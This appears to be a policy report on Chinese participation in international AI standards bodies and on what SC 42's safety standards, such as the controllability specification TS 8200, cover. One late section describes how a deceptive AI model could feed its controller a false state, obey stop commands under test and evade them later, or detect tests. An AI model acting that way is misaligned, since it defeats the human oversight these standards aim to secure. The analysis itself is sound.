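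Influence depends on which documents a country's editors work on, as well as how many. German editors edited the amendment to SC 42's AI terminology, the standard on impact assessment and the one on auditors. British editors edited the amendment to the framework for machine-learning systems and the documents on bias and on logging. The two Chinese editors worked on controllability and knowledge engineering. The German posts offer more influence than the others over how companies everywhere describe and audit AI.

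The number of SC 42 projects with a Chinese editor stayed about the same between 2022 and late 2025, while the committee's programme nearly doubled. Exovera found five among the 32 projects under way in 2022, or about 16 per cent. One of the five was a report that the same study elsewhere dates to December 2021, so the true number may have been four. In late 2025 there were five out of 61, or about 8 per cent.

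These were a different five projects. All of the 2022 projects are now on CESI's published list, so Chinese editors do complete their projects. But none of the eight documents that SC 42 published in the year to September 2025 is on that list. SC 42 also added 17 projects that year, and four of the new subjects in its business plan match titles that CESI describes as Chinese-led. If these are the same projects, they make up nearly a quarter of the additions. Even so, if SC 42 finished everything now in progress and added nothing else, the Chinese share of its publications would fall from 15 to about 11 per cent.

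Chinese-led work is concentrated in working group 5, the one with the Chinese convenor. At least six of the 11 documents on CESI's list belong to that group, and Chinese experts lead three of the five projects the group planned for the following year. Most of these concern performance, efficiency and methods. Only two of the 11 documents deal directly with safety, one on controllability and the other on the risks of generative AI.

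### The claim of 78 standards

On 24 November 2026 China's market regulator said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). CESI's list from eleven months earlier had only 11 entries. Sun Wei, an official in the regulator's standards department, said 29 of the 78 are general standards, on subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing.

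Work in other committees probably explains most of the difference. The regulator said 15 technical bodies had worked on the 49 sectoral standards, which mostly cover subjects outside SC 42. Chinese experts are well established in some of these fields. JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, has a working group on smart cities, and Exovera found that all of the group's convenors and secretaries up to 2022 were Chinese.

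Some of the 29 general standards probably come from elsewhere too. JTC 1 has a separate subcommittee for user interfaces, where work on human-computer interaction would naturally belong. According to Exovera, experts from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation led an ISO/IEC project on labelling emotions in data and helped draft another on speech interfaces. At its November 2025 meeting, JTC 1 also set up a group on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. The group has a Chinese convenor, and SESEC reports that China promoted its creation.

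The regulator may also be counting texts from the ITU and the IEEE. Xinhua doesn't specify whether all 78 come from ISO and IEC. Including the ITU would raise the total a lot, because Chinese editors were working on more than half of its AI projects in 2022.

The word "led" is a third source of inflation, because neither Xinhua's report nor CESI's list defines it. Officials do distinguish leading from taking part, since the Standardization Administration of China asks its committees to report the number of international standards for each separately. CESI counts a project that has an American co-editor. The regulator seems to include unfinished work, since one of its examples is the guidance on generative AI risks, which Xinhua calls a proposal and which was still a draft in December 2025.

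The figures of 78 and 11 could both be correct, but only the second can support a claim about China's share, because it comes with a total and with titles that outsiders can look up.

### Posts and proposals in the ITU

China's rise in the ITU's standards branch has been much steeper. SESEC, citing Chinese media, gives the number of posts each country's organisations held in two periods. The first row covers the chairs and vice-chairs of study groups and their working parties.

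| Posts | China, 2001–2004 | China, 2017–2020 | United States, 2001–2004 | United States, 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs and vice-chairs | 1 | 25 | 22 | 5 |
| Rapporteurs | 3 | 89 | 60 | 16 |

China had 89 of the organisation's 317 rapporteurs (28 per cent), and South Korea was next with 13 per cent. China did best in posts with little competition. It had two of the 11 study group chairs, the same as Japan, but ten vice-chairs, more than any other country. Exovera points out that a study group can have five or more vice-chairs, so almost any country that wants such a post can get one.

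The newest figure comes from *Innovation Drives Development, Cooperation Creates Prosperity*, a Chinese government brochure for the country's campaign to keep its seat on the ITU Council. It counts 25 Chinese experts as chairs or vice-chairs, including those in the ITU's radio and development branches and the Council's own working groups. The figure for 2017–2020 was also 25, but it covered only standards work. Unless several of the 25 experts in the brochure hold more than one post, China now has fewer chairs and vice-chairs in ITU standards work than it had then. The brochure has no figure for rapporteurs.

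Contributions with a Chinese sponsor or co-sponsor also grew, from 448 in 2012 (29 per cent of the total) to 1,055 in 2021 (53 per cent), according to Exovera. American organisations submitted about 150 to 250 a year throughout, usually around a tenth of the total. A contribution can be anything from a complete draft to a correction, so these percentages measure activity better than authorship.

Most of this work has nothing to do with AI. For example, an employee of CAICT chairs the group that coordinates standards for quantum key distribution, a way of protecting communications (ITU, 2025). On AI, Exovera counted 28 ITU projects that began in the 2017–2020 study period, and 19 of them had a Chinese editor or supporting organisation. In the next period, 11 of 19 AI projects had a Chinese editor. The two counts use different definitions, so the lower share isn't evidence of a decline. Both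 shares are several times larger than China's share of AI work in SC 42.

A few companies account for much of the activity. Between 2017 and 2022, eight organisations each supported more than 100 ITU projects. Seven were Chinese and the other was a South Korean research institute. Huawei supported the most, with 274, followed by China Unicom with 248, China Telecom with 204, and China Mobile and ZTE with 189 each. China's industry ministry supported 131. Most of these organisations are telecoms companies, so the ITU figures provide very little information about Alibaba, Tencent or the start-ups that build language models.

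A count by country can also credit a company's work to the wrong country. The ITU classifies members by the location of their headquarters, so it treats Huawei's subsidiary Futurewei as American. From 2018 to 2020, Richard Li of Futurewei chaired an ITU group on future networks in which Huawei staff did much of the drafting. A count by headquarters would credit that post to the United States. Counting by nationality can also mislead, because some Westerners who hold leading posts in standards bodies work for Huawei.

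China went from 15 members in the ITU's standards branch in 2012 to 95 in July 2022, overtaking the United States, which had 83. China's lead comes from universities and similar institutions, of which it had 37 and the United States 11. The United States still had slightly more members in the two categories that companies usually join.

There is no equivalent count for the IEEE, though the roster of its AI standards committee includes a few Alibaba and Huawei names. The Chinese mirror committee's knowledge graph group also points to the IEEE 2807 series, which covers systems that store facts as a network of linked items. In that series, SESEC lists an architecture from 2022, technical requirements from 2024, and guidelines for finance, power and other industries. These examples can't be turned into a percentage without a list of editors and the total number of IEEE AI standards.

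### Targets, subsidies and bloc votes

The Chinese government wants these numbers to rise, and people who worry about Chinese influence start with that fact. The industry ministry's 2024 guidelines set targets of creating at least 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026 and taking part in 20 international ones. The international target isn't demanding, because Chinese experts were already leading or had led 11 documents in SC 42, and a country can take part in a project just by having an expert in the group.

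Chinese standards committees also have to report their results. Exovera found a form on which they enter how many chairs, secretaries and registered experts they have in ISO and IEC, how many international standards they have led, and how many of their required votes they cast. This gives officials a reason to collect posts even if the posts aren't useful. In July 2025 the mirror committee said it would submit more proposals to SC 42, turn Chinese standards into international ones, and take leading roles in governance, trustworthiness and data. A Chinese convenor for the working group on data would fit that plan.

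Chinese authorities also reward standards work. In March 2022 the Chaoyang district of Beijing offered up to 30,000 yuan (then a little under $5,000), the highest rate in its scheme, to any organisation that had helped to write an international standard. A national prize for standards work gives special consideration to experts who have held posts in ISO, IEC or the ITU.

Payments like these work best where proposals take little effort. A telecoms company can submit many contributions to an ITU study group in a year, and Exovera reports that some parts of the Chinese government have encouraged companies to split one submission into several. An SC 42 project usually takes years, and $5,000 would pay for a few weeks of an engineer's time at most, so a local subsidy is unlikely to explain why Huawei or Alibaba takes part.

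The most serious allegation, reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, is that Chinese participants in two meetings on telecoms standards were under orders to vote for Huawei's proposal. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) brought the allegation into the AI debate in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They call voting under such orders a blatant violation of the norms and rules of standards organisations.

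Such an order would achieve little in an SC 42 ballot, where China has a single vote. It could matter more in IEEE working groups whose members vote as individuals, or in an ISO/IEC working group, where ten people repeating the same point may look like broad support. There is no public evidence that Chinese companies have coordinated their delegates in this way in either kind of group when working on AI standards.

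Smart cities are the best example of how much influence a determined country can gain within the rules. In 2013, China proposed that JTC 1 study smart cities. JTC 1 set up a study group that November and appointed two CESI employees as convenor and secretary. Two years later, at a meeting in Beijing, JTC 1 turned the study group into a permanent working group, and Chinese experts held all its leading posts until at least 2022. Exovera argues that this influence comes from joining early and writing the vocabularies and architectures that later standards build on.

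China hasn't managed this in SC 42. Two of China's six published documents there, the knowledge engineering architecture and the report on computational approaches, are of the same type. But a German edits the amendment to the terminology that the rest of SC 42's work relies on, and Americans have provided the chair and the secretariat from the start.

### Does leading the work bring influence?

Sheehan and Feldgoise argue that Washington has misunderstood the problem. They say that anyone pushing a bad standard must get it past the committee and then persuade people to use it. In a committee that works by consensus, other companies and countries can resist the text. If it passes anyway, the industry can ignore it because the standard is voluntary. A committee that can't agree may also publish more than one option and let buyers choose, as ISO did with shipping containers.

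To find out how often manipulation happens, the two researchers read 15 submissions that American private organisations, mostly industry associations, had sent to NIST. The agency had asked about China's role in international standards and whether the standards were being written to suit China. One submission described a case of undue Chinese influence, two others said that the concern existed, and the remaining 12 did neither. Standards professionals also told the researchers in private that manipulation was the exception.

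This is useful evidence because the associations represent companies that compete with Chinese ones and would have gained from complaining. It is also thin, because the submissions date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and cover every kind of technology. Sheehan and Feldgoise note that organisations may have kept quiet because they feared retaliation in China or an overreaction by the American government. They call their conclusion tentative and recommend a proper survey of people who work on standards.

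Their argument is stronger against cheating than against influence in general. They accept that whoever writes an early draft has an outsized effect on the final text, and that the Chinese government helps its companies by paying for engineers who write good drafts. A company can gain an advantage this way without breaking any rules. The fact that standards are voluntary is also a weaker safeguard when governments adopt them in regulation, as China and the EU sometimes do.

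The two researchers warn that if China can easily get a domestic standard approved by the ITU, it can then require foreign companies to follow that standard in China and defend the requirement under world trade rules on the grounds that the standard is international. China would gain this influence even if nobody outside the country ever used the standard.

Exovera reached a similar view of the organisations. Most of the industry experts whose comments it reviewed thought that ISO and IEC had strong enough rules to stop any one country from dominating, but that the ITU did not. On AI, it concluded that SC 42 is "not an area where China is particularly influential". Exovera is a defence contractor's subsidiary and was writing for the American government, so it had little reason to play down a Chinese threat, which makes this finding more credible. The finding is four years old, but the editor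 counts since then are consistent with it.

Even in the ITU, submitting many proposals produces documents but doesn't guarantee control of the text. It produces documents because the organisation rejects almost nothing. Of 2,766 projects between 2017 and 2022, Exovera found only two with the status "not approved", and neither had a Chinese sponsor. On one topic about networks for 5G, Chinese members submitted 374 contributions and American members 134, but Americans held both rapporteur posts and edited 31 of the 70 projects, while Chinese members edited 14.

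Huawei also failed to get the ITU to adopt the proposal that mattered most to it. In 2019 it proposed "New IP", a redesign of the basic rules for sending data over the internet, with support from two Chinese telecoms operators and the industry ministry. Critics, including the IETF, warned that it could split the internet into separate networks. Despite China's rapporteurs and thousands of contributions, an ITU study group voted in December 2020 to reject all work on New IP and banned discussion of it until March 2022.

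Submitting many proposals can reduce influence. Exovera reports complaints from standards experts that Chinese delegates submit many weak proposals that solve no real problem. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, some American companies have stopped taking part in the ITU's standards work because of the volume of proposals. China then leads a larger share of the work in an organisation that fewer of its competitors care about. People who work on standards told other researchers that being trusted may give a delegate more influence than votes, contributions or attendance, and none of the counts here measure trust.

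SC 42's resolutions are a more direct test because they record which countries object. In October 2024, the committee considered six requests to start a ballot on a new document.

| Proposed document | Editor's country | Objections | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing machine-learning models | China | 2 | 7 |
| Removing personal identifiers from training data | India | 1 | 1 |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | 3 | 3 |
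| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | 2 | 2 |
| Framework for human-machine teaming | Japan | 0 | 1 |
| Quality of generative AI output data | India | 4 | 4 |

All six proposals went to a ballot. The United States and the United Kingdom objected to the Chinese-led proposal, but each also objected to three of the others. Two Indian-led proposals drew more objections than the Chinese one. The seven abstentions on the Chinese-led proposal stand out, and could reflect unease about China or indifference to the subject. CESI now lists the document as an approved project, so the proposal passed its ballot.

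Nothing in these votes suggests that Western countries routinely oppose Chinese proposals, or that China can rely on a group of friendly countries to support them. China's own delegation didn't object to or abstain from any of the 68 resolutions at the two plenaries in 2024. This fits a remark that Exovera quotes from earlier interviews, that Chinese participants "rarely block anything". But plenary resolutions are only part of the process, and China may have been more assertive in comments on drafts or in ballots whose results aren't public.

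The draft on generative AI risks shows that leading a project can give limited control over its content. It is the most prominent Chinese-led project in SC 42, and the market regulator presented it as the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. Yet even Alibaba Cloud, whose staff contribute to the draft, doubts that its provisions would suit China. If Chinese experts had full control over the text, they would presumably have written one they could use at home.

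## Which safety standards are written in ISO/IEC SC 42?

SC 42's safety work covers control over AI systems, human oversight, risk management, functional safety, neural network robustness, testing, and incident reporting. Chinese experts led the document on control, ISO/IEC TS 8200, and they lead the draft on generative AI risks, ISO/IEC TS 25568. CESI's list of Chinese-led projects includes none of the other documents below.

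| Subject | Document | Content | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Mostly guidance, some requirements | Published in April 2024 |
| Human oversight | ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance | Unpublished |
| Risk management | ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance | Published in 2023 |
| Functional safety | ISO/IEC TS 22440, parts 1 to 3 | Requirements, guidance and examples | Unpublished |
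| Robustness | ISO/IEC 24029 series | Background report and a methodology | Two parts published |
| Testing | ISO/IEC 42119 series | Requirements and guidance | First specification published, more planned |
| Incident reporting | New project | Not public | Unpublished |

The statuses come from *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, the catalogue of the online shop iTeh Standards. Most of these texts cover how a company designs, checks or manages an AI system. They contain little about dangers specific to the most capable models, such as deceiving their testers.

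### What TS 8200 means by control

Work on TS 8200 began in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and took 32 months, according to the dates in AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024* (2024). The 34-page specification applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2024* (2024) lists it under trustworthiness, which is working group 3's field, so the Chinese editor probably worked under that group's Irish convenor.

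ISO/IEC's specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of an AI system. The controller can be an authorised human or another external agent, including software that uses reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error. A company could therefore meet the definition by having one machine supervise another, without a human monitoring either.

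To be controllable, a system must show the controller its state, through its internal parameters or observable behaviour, and must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A system with a stop button but no indication of what it is doing would not qualify.

A state is a stage of the system's operation. Many AI systems have parameters that vary continuously, so designers have to divide their ranges into distinct states. The specification recommends that each state be meaningful for the system's task and last long enough for people to test it. Qualified people should be able to observe the state, for example in system logs, and a defined set of operations should put the system into it.

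A state is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states, including uncertain ones, are unsafe, so designers can't count a state as safe just because nothing has gone wrong in it yet.

Stability is a separate property, which a system has while its parameters and behaviour stay within a set tolerance. A vehicle driving steadily towards a wall is therefore stable but unsafe. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system can't receive or carry out feasible instructions. Possible causes include broken communications, defects, a lack of resources and security problems.

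Controllers act on a system through control points, such as a switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of these points and another takes them over, sometimes with a confirmation. The specification calls these steps disengagement and engagement. The transfer changes only who can give the system instructions, not what the system is doing.

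### An operator takes over a forklift

An invented example shows how the definitions fit together. Fleet-management software acts as the controller of a warehouse's driverless forklifts by giving them destinations and speed limits. The designers have defined states such as driving, lifting, waiting and stopped, and a human supervisor can see each forklift's state on a screen.

Dust covers one forklift's camera, and the screen shows that it is still driving but can no longer reliably detect obstacles. Nobody knows whether the aisle ahead is clear, so the forklift's state is uncertain and therefore unsafe. The supervisor asks for control. The fleet software releases the steering, speed setting and brake, and the supervisor's console takes them over. The forklift then confirms the change.

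The forklift is still moving at this point, so the supervisor now has to stop it with the brake instruction. A stopped forklift isn't necessarily safe, since it might be blocking a fire exit. Once someone has cleaned the camera, the supervisor releases the same control points and the fleet software resumes control of them.

Under the specification, designers should estimate the cost of the takeover, including time, space, energy, materials and outside effects. The takeover takes time and the supervisor's attention, and other forklifts may have to go around the blocked aisle, which is an outside effect. A company that ignored such effects might build a takeover procedure that works in a demonstration but that staff avoid using on a busy day.

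There can also be uncertainty on both sides during the handover. The supervisor might assume that the software will brake until the takeover is complete, when the software has already given up control. The forklift might enter a new state while the supervisor is still reacting to the old one. The specification calls for the handover to be carefully designed to remove or reduce this uncertainty. If the wireless connection fails and the forklift can't receive commands, it is out of control even if it is driving perfectly.

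Testing has two parts, verification and validation. In engineering, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. TS 8200 divides verification into functional and non-functional tests. For the forklift, a functional test could check that the brake command leads to the stopped state, and a non-functional test could measure how long this takes when the network is busy. TS 8200 also covers retrospective validation and gives examples of how to document the results.

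A company that follows TS 8200 has to identify its system's states, build the control points, decide where a handover can happen, and test the handover. The document describes itself as primarily guidance, but it includes general requirements and additional ones for systems that keep learning after release. It also defines levels of controllability.

Canada has republished ISO/IEC TS 8200 as a national document, according to AI Standards Hub's *CSA ISO/IEC TS 8200*. Similarly, *Statement 27* of an Australian government standard requires agencies to do controllability testing to verify human oversight and control. The shared word "controllability" isn't evidence that Australia took the idea from SC 42.

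### Adding a human

TS 8200 deliberately does not specify who or what exercises control. It describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight, which is the subject of ISO/IEC 42105. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 revised the scope of 42105 to cover human control and monitoring of AI systems throughout their life cycle. The new scope states that 42105 "extends ISO/IEC TS 8200".

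In the warehouse, TS 8200 would cover whether the supervisor's brake command reaches the forklift. Guidance on oversight also has to cover the supervisor. A supervisor watching 40 forklifts may miss the warning, and one who has never driven a forklift may not know what to do after taking over.

ISO/IEC TR 24368, an older SC 42 report on ethics, addresses some of these questions. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024) explains that the report treats oversight as a way to keep important decisions subject to human review. This involves including a qualified person in the process, for instance to authorise automated decisions, and thinking critically about which decisions to delegate to AI and when. The paper divides oversight into understanding, monitoring and intervention, and finds that the ethics report gives priority to intervention. TS 8200 has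 a similar emphasis, but it also requires that the controller can see the system's state.

The resolution that changed the scope of 42105 doesn't name the project's editor. CESI's December 2025 list, as published by SESEC, doesn't include the project, so the editor is probably not Chinese. The project was an approved work item in October 2024, when working group 3 scheduled sessions on it, and as of April 2026 the catalogue still didn't list it as published. Judging by its scope, it contains guidance but no requirements, so a company could use it to design supervisors' jobs but couldn't fail an audit against it.

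### Risk management and functional safety

ISO/IEC 23894 is the broadest of these documents. Although it is a full international standard, it contains only guidance on how to manage risks specific to AI and make this part of an organisation's ordinary work. A company that follows it identifies the risks of its AI systems, assesses them and decides how to treat them. Each organisation can adapt the process to its own circumstances, so two companies could follow it and reach different conclusions about the same model.

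*Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (Sankaran, 2025) compares ISO's AI standards with regulation in the EU, Colorado and China. Sankaran, a researcher at the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, argues that voluntary guidance such as ISO/IEC 23894 may be enough in the EU, where a law supports it, but is weaker in the United States, and recommends making risk audits mandatory. The paper compares texts, so it can't show how companies behave, but the incentive it describes is plausible, since a company that finds a risk that is expensive to fix has little reason to act on guidance alone.

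China's standard on managing AI risks, GB/T 46347, builds on 23894 but is more demanding. It follows the international text's description of the process, then adds its own grades of risk, requirements for an organisation's abilities and a numerical method of assessment. SESEC describes it as neither an adoption nor a modified version of 23894.

The word "control" can cause confusion because 23894 and TS 8200 use it differently. In 23894 it refers to an organisation's ability to restrict activities that create risk, for example by requiring two people to approve each release. In TS 8200 it means acting on the AI system itself. A company might therefore have many controls in the first sense but no reliable way to stop its model.

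SC 42's technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. An example of such equipment is a light curtain, a row of beams that stops a factory press when a hand passes through. The report distinguishes three ways AI can be involved. An AI camera could replace the light curtain, a conventional light curtain could protect people from an AI-controlled robot, or engineers could use AI to help design the protection.

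TS 22440 will turn this descriptive report into requirements. In April 2024, SC 42 decided to split the project into three parts, with requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2 and examples in part 3. Part 1 will cover processes, technical methods, system architectures and how security threats can make a system unsafe. A company that claims to follow part 1 will have to meet its requirements, so it may be the most demanding document in this group.

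The joint group that drafts the series includes experts from an IEC subcommittee for industrial safety systems. The group's convenor from SC 42 is Italian. Publication was due in April 2026, but the plan that SC 42 circulated in September 2025 listed two ballots still to come and allowed up to 36 months for publication. The European committee for AI standards is due to vote alongside SC 42 and the IEC subcommittee. The drafters already expect a second edition, which could become a full international standard.

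### Robustness, testing and incidents

A neural network is robust if it keeps working properly when its inputs or circumstances change. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series is a technical report on existing ways to assess robustness. Part 2, a full standard, gives a methodology for using formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has a certain property.

Suppose a network correctly identifies a stop sign in a photo. Ordinary testing might try 1,000 darker and lighter versions of the photo, while a formal proof could show that no brightness change of up to, say, 5 per cent would alter the answer. A company following part 2 has to choose a suitable method, define the property it wants to prove and manage the analysis. The scope does not include a minimum level of robustness.

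The series' French editor, Arnault Ioualalen, is also chief executive of Numalis. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions*, Numalis develops software that uses formal methods to check the robustness of AI. It therefore has a commercial interest in the methods that part 2 describes. Such overlaps are hard to avoid, because people who know a technique well enough to edit a standard often work for a company that sells it. A draft can therefore serve a company's interests without government involvement.

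Part 3 was an approved work item in October 2024. SC 42 had also registered a preliminary project for part 5, which would apply the methodology to other kinds of AI algorithm. Neither appears in the April 2026 catalogue.

SC 42's work on testing has also produced a published technical specification that applies an older series on software testing to AI. It contains requirements and guidance. Testers choose which parts of an AI system to test, and how, based on the system's risks. A company that uses AI to sort job applications, for example, would test for different failures than one that uses it to inspect welds.

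The ISO/IEC 42119 series is meant to go much further. The 2025 plan schedules an ontology of software testing, a formal map of its concepts, for the following 12 months. An introduction and a part on testing machine-learning systems that don't learn after release are planned within 36 months. A part on systems that keep learning is five or more years away, although TS 8200 has contained controllability requirements for such systems since 2024. The plan doesn't list every part of the series, so there may be other testing projects.

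Incident reporting is the least developed subject. The same plan lists it as a new area of work but doesn't give an editor, a document type or a publication date, so it is unclear whether the resulting document will contain requirements. A standard could help companies describe incidents in the same way, which would make it easier to compare failures in China and the United States.

### Who disagreed with whom

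The clearest dispute on record was between two committees, over the testing work. SC 7, JTC 1's software engineering subcommittee, proposed its own standard on testing machine-learning systems. In April 2024, SC 42 unanimously approved a response saying that the proposal overlapped significantly with a specification already under way and that it would prefer the project not to go ahead. If it did, SC 42 wanted it placed in the group that the two subcommittees run jointly. That group has one convenor from each subcommittee, and both are British.

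The resolution to base the oversight guidance on TS 8200 also passed unanimously, so the Western delegations present accepted a Chinese-led specification as the foundation for a document on human control of AI. At the same meeting, SC 42 agreed without a recorded objection to ballot a standard on measuring the performance of AI systems, with one Chinese and one American co-editor. The United States did object to the proposal on lightweight AI, which had a South Korean nominee as editor.

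TS 8200 changed between proposal and publication, which suggests that the experts did more than approve a Chinese draft. The original proposal, as it appears on the British standards body BSI's consultation page, *Information technology -- Artificial intelligence -- Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, addressed the safety of "end-users". The published text refers to users and other persons, which includes a warehouse worker who walks past the forklift.

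Another change weakened the text. In the proposal, a transfer of control "should be easily executable", but the published introduction only describes a handover within reasonable limits of time and complexity as the ideal. It's not public who asked for these changes, and neither clearly reflects a Chinese or Western position.

Experts interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi described a disagreement over fairness between two Western countries, the United States and Britain. Under an American rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. One interviewee said it would be illegal in Britain to use an AI system built to a standard based on this rule. Others doubted that an international committee could standardise fairness at all, because countries have different values and equality laws.

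Alibaba Cloud's doubts about the draft on generative AI risks concern how the draft would be used within China, and nobody has reported a fight over it in SC 42. Comments on drafts are not public, so there may have been stronger disagreements. The available evidence points to disputes over territory, wording and national law, but not to a regular division between China and the West.

### How much applies to the most capable models?

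Most of these documents are general enough to apply to an advanced language model, but their scopes don't mention dangerous capabilities or deception. A company could use ISO/IEC 23894 to manage the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon, but it would still have to decide how to test for that ability, what result would be concerning and whether to release the model anyway. Two companies could follow the same guidance and make these difficult decisions differently.

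TS 8200 comes closest to addressing the problem of losing control of an AI system. Its definition of an out-of-control state is broad enough to include a model that won't carry out a feasible instruction, whatever the reason. But the causes it lists are the kind engineers know from other machines. Unlike a broken radio link, a deceptive model might hide the problem by reporting a false state to its controller. It might also obey a stop command during a test and look for a way around it later.

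This is a problem for both of the specification's conditions. The controller needs an accurate picture of the system, but a language model's account of what it is doing may be wrong. Showing the controller the model's internal parameters would help little if nobody could interpret them. Tests of the control points are also less convincing if the model can recognise a test and behave differently.

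In an AI agent, TS 8200's recommendations on states are more useful for the software around the model, such as permissions and stop commands, than for the model's reasoning. An agent that books travel could have clear states for searching, waiting for approval and paying, and a person could take over before it pays. Designers would find it much harder to define a state called "planning to mislead the user", because they would need a reliable way to detect it.

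SC 42's 2025 plan gives agents fairly high priority. Working group 2 intended to look at data management for agents within 12 months, and working group 4 intended to look at possible projects on agents within 36 months. Working group 5, which has the Chinese convenor, lists a "potential AGI related topic" five or more years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If the group started in September 2030 and took as long as TS 8200 did, it would publish the result in 2033.

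According to SESEC, the Chinese mirror committee said in July 2025 that it would promote its AI benchmarks internationally, including frameworks for evaluating AGI. It was also working on a national guidance document for evaluating the alignment of large language models. "Alignment" can mean anything from following a user's instructions to obeying official content rules, and SESEC doesn't specify which is intended. The document's title is still closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than most titles on SC 42's programme.

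### Should a slow committee write early standards?

Roberts and Ziosi argue that SC 42 and similar bodies shouldn't try to standardise the frontier of AI. They distinguish "trailing-edge" problems, where good practice is well established, from "leading-edge" ones, where the technical methods are still changing. They say formal standards bodies should write general rules and management processes for the trailing edge, and leave the detailed methods to industry groups and government AI safety institutes, which can work faster.

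A manufacturer can build and test a shipping container from a standard that gives its dimensions and required strength. A standard for advanced AI can require a company to evaluate its model, but the company also needs up-to-date tests, and some of the model's important properties may only appear once people use it. A committee that takes up to three years to agree on a text can't keep those tests current.

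SC 42's record supports them on speed. Its specification on treating bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791, came out almost two years after ChatGPT but covers classification and regression, in which a system sorts cases or predicts numbers. Roberts and Ziosi question how well it applies to language models, which produce text. Their interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers sometimes reopened nearly settled questions.

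ISO and IEC have faster procedures, such as allowing an outside organisation to submit for approval a specification it has already written. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that these solve the problem, because they are still slow compared with AI development and give other experts less opportunity to examine a text that a company may have written for its own benefit. They also reject leaving everything to newer organisations, because companies have little incentive to cooperate on preventing harm without outside pressure, and formal standards bodies already have links to regulators and certification.

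There is a good case for starting early on some subjects, such as the one TS 8200 covers. Few people were using AI agents when SC 42 took up the proposal in 2021, but the committee could still define a controller, a handover and an out-of-control state because these ideas don't depend on a particular kind of model. The vocabulary was ready when SC 42 needed a basis for its guidance on human oversight. If the committee had waited for established practice, China, the EU and the United States might have settled on different terms first.

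SC 42 can also revise its early documents. It published a specification on measuring classification performance in 2022 and is now expanding it to other tasks. Its work on functional safety went from a descriptive report to a draft specification with requirements, and may later become a full standard. Such revisions are slow, but they allow for corrections. However, a government or large customer could make an immature text compulsory before experts have corrected it.

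Roberts and Ziosi's evidence comes mainly from fairness in language models, where countries disagree about values as well as methods. Their argument is strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities, which must change as the models do. It is weaker for definitions, handover procedures and the contents of incident reports, which can remain useful when the technology changes. SC 42 could reasonably begin work on these before practice has settled.

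The division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi propose would also affect who gets to work together. The faster institutions they have in mind include the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders are all American companies, and AI safety institutes, which answer to their own governments. If those bodies develop the tests while SC 42 writes the general rules, Chinese engineers could help decide that a company must evaluate its model but have little say in how. MLCommons, an official liaison of SC 42, offers one link, but they found that the committee's ties to the AI safety institutes appeared weak.

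## What do the companies work on in ITU study groups and IEEE working groups?

Chinese telecoms companies and a Chinese government institute propose much of the ITU's work on testing AI models and securing AI agents. The American companies that build the best-known models rarely appear in this work. In the IEEE, Chinese companies have led standards on machine learning with private data, while Western academics have led much of the work on ethics.

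### The ITU groups that handle AI

The ITU's standards branch has ten study groups (ITU, 2025). ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) describes AI work in eight of them, but three matter most to AI companies.

Study group 21 covers multimedia and has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations, the ITU's word for its standards, on subjects from image compression to robots. Study group 13 covers future networks, where AI can balance traffic and AI agents may soon communicate with each other. Study group 17 covers security, including threats to agents and ways to establish an agent's identity. The ITU counts over 470 AI standards and related publications, but this includes unfinished drafts, and much of the work is about running telecoms networks rather than keeping AI systems safe.

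A study group can approve a Recommendation in two ways. For most technical texts, the group gives its "consent", members then have four weeks to comment, and the text passes if nobody raises a substantial problem. Texts with regulatory implications go through a slower process, in which the ITU consults governments before the group decides.

Anyone can look up who submits a document to the ITU, but usually only members can read it. In September 2025, for example, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom and Huawei jointly asked study group 21 to consent to a draft called F.AICSS, which means they considered it ready for approval. ITU's *F.AICSS* (2025), the public record of the request, doesn't spell out the abbreviation or describe what the draft would require.

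Chinese members also try to set the agenda. In May 2025, China Telecom, ZTE and China's industry ministry submitted *Coordinated implementation of WTSA Resolution 101 on AI technologies* (ITU, 2025), a proposal for carrying out an AI resolution that the ITU's standards branch had adopted the year before. That September the same three, joined by CAICT and a Beijing university, proposed a "strategic realignment" of study group 21 (ITU, 2025). A Chinese company and the ministry can submit a document together in the ITU, whereas in ISO the company's idea reaches the committee through the national body.

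### Testing foundation models

The ITU's most prominent AI safety work is on testing foundation models, which developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. On 1 April 2024 China Telecom and the industry ministry proposed a standard for benchmarking these models, according to ITU's *New* (2024). The ITU approved it as Recommendation F.748.44 on 16 March 2025.

That took less than a year, while SC 42 needed 37 months for its guidance on impact assessment. But the ITU took 28 months over a companion text, F.748.77, which it registered in August 2023 and approved in December 2025.

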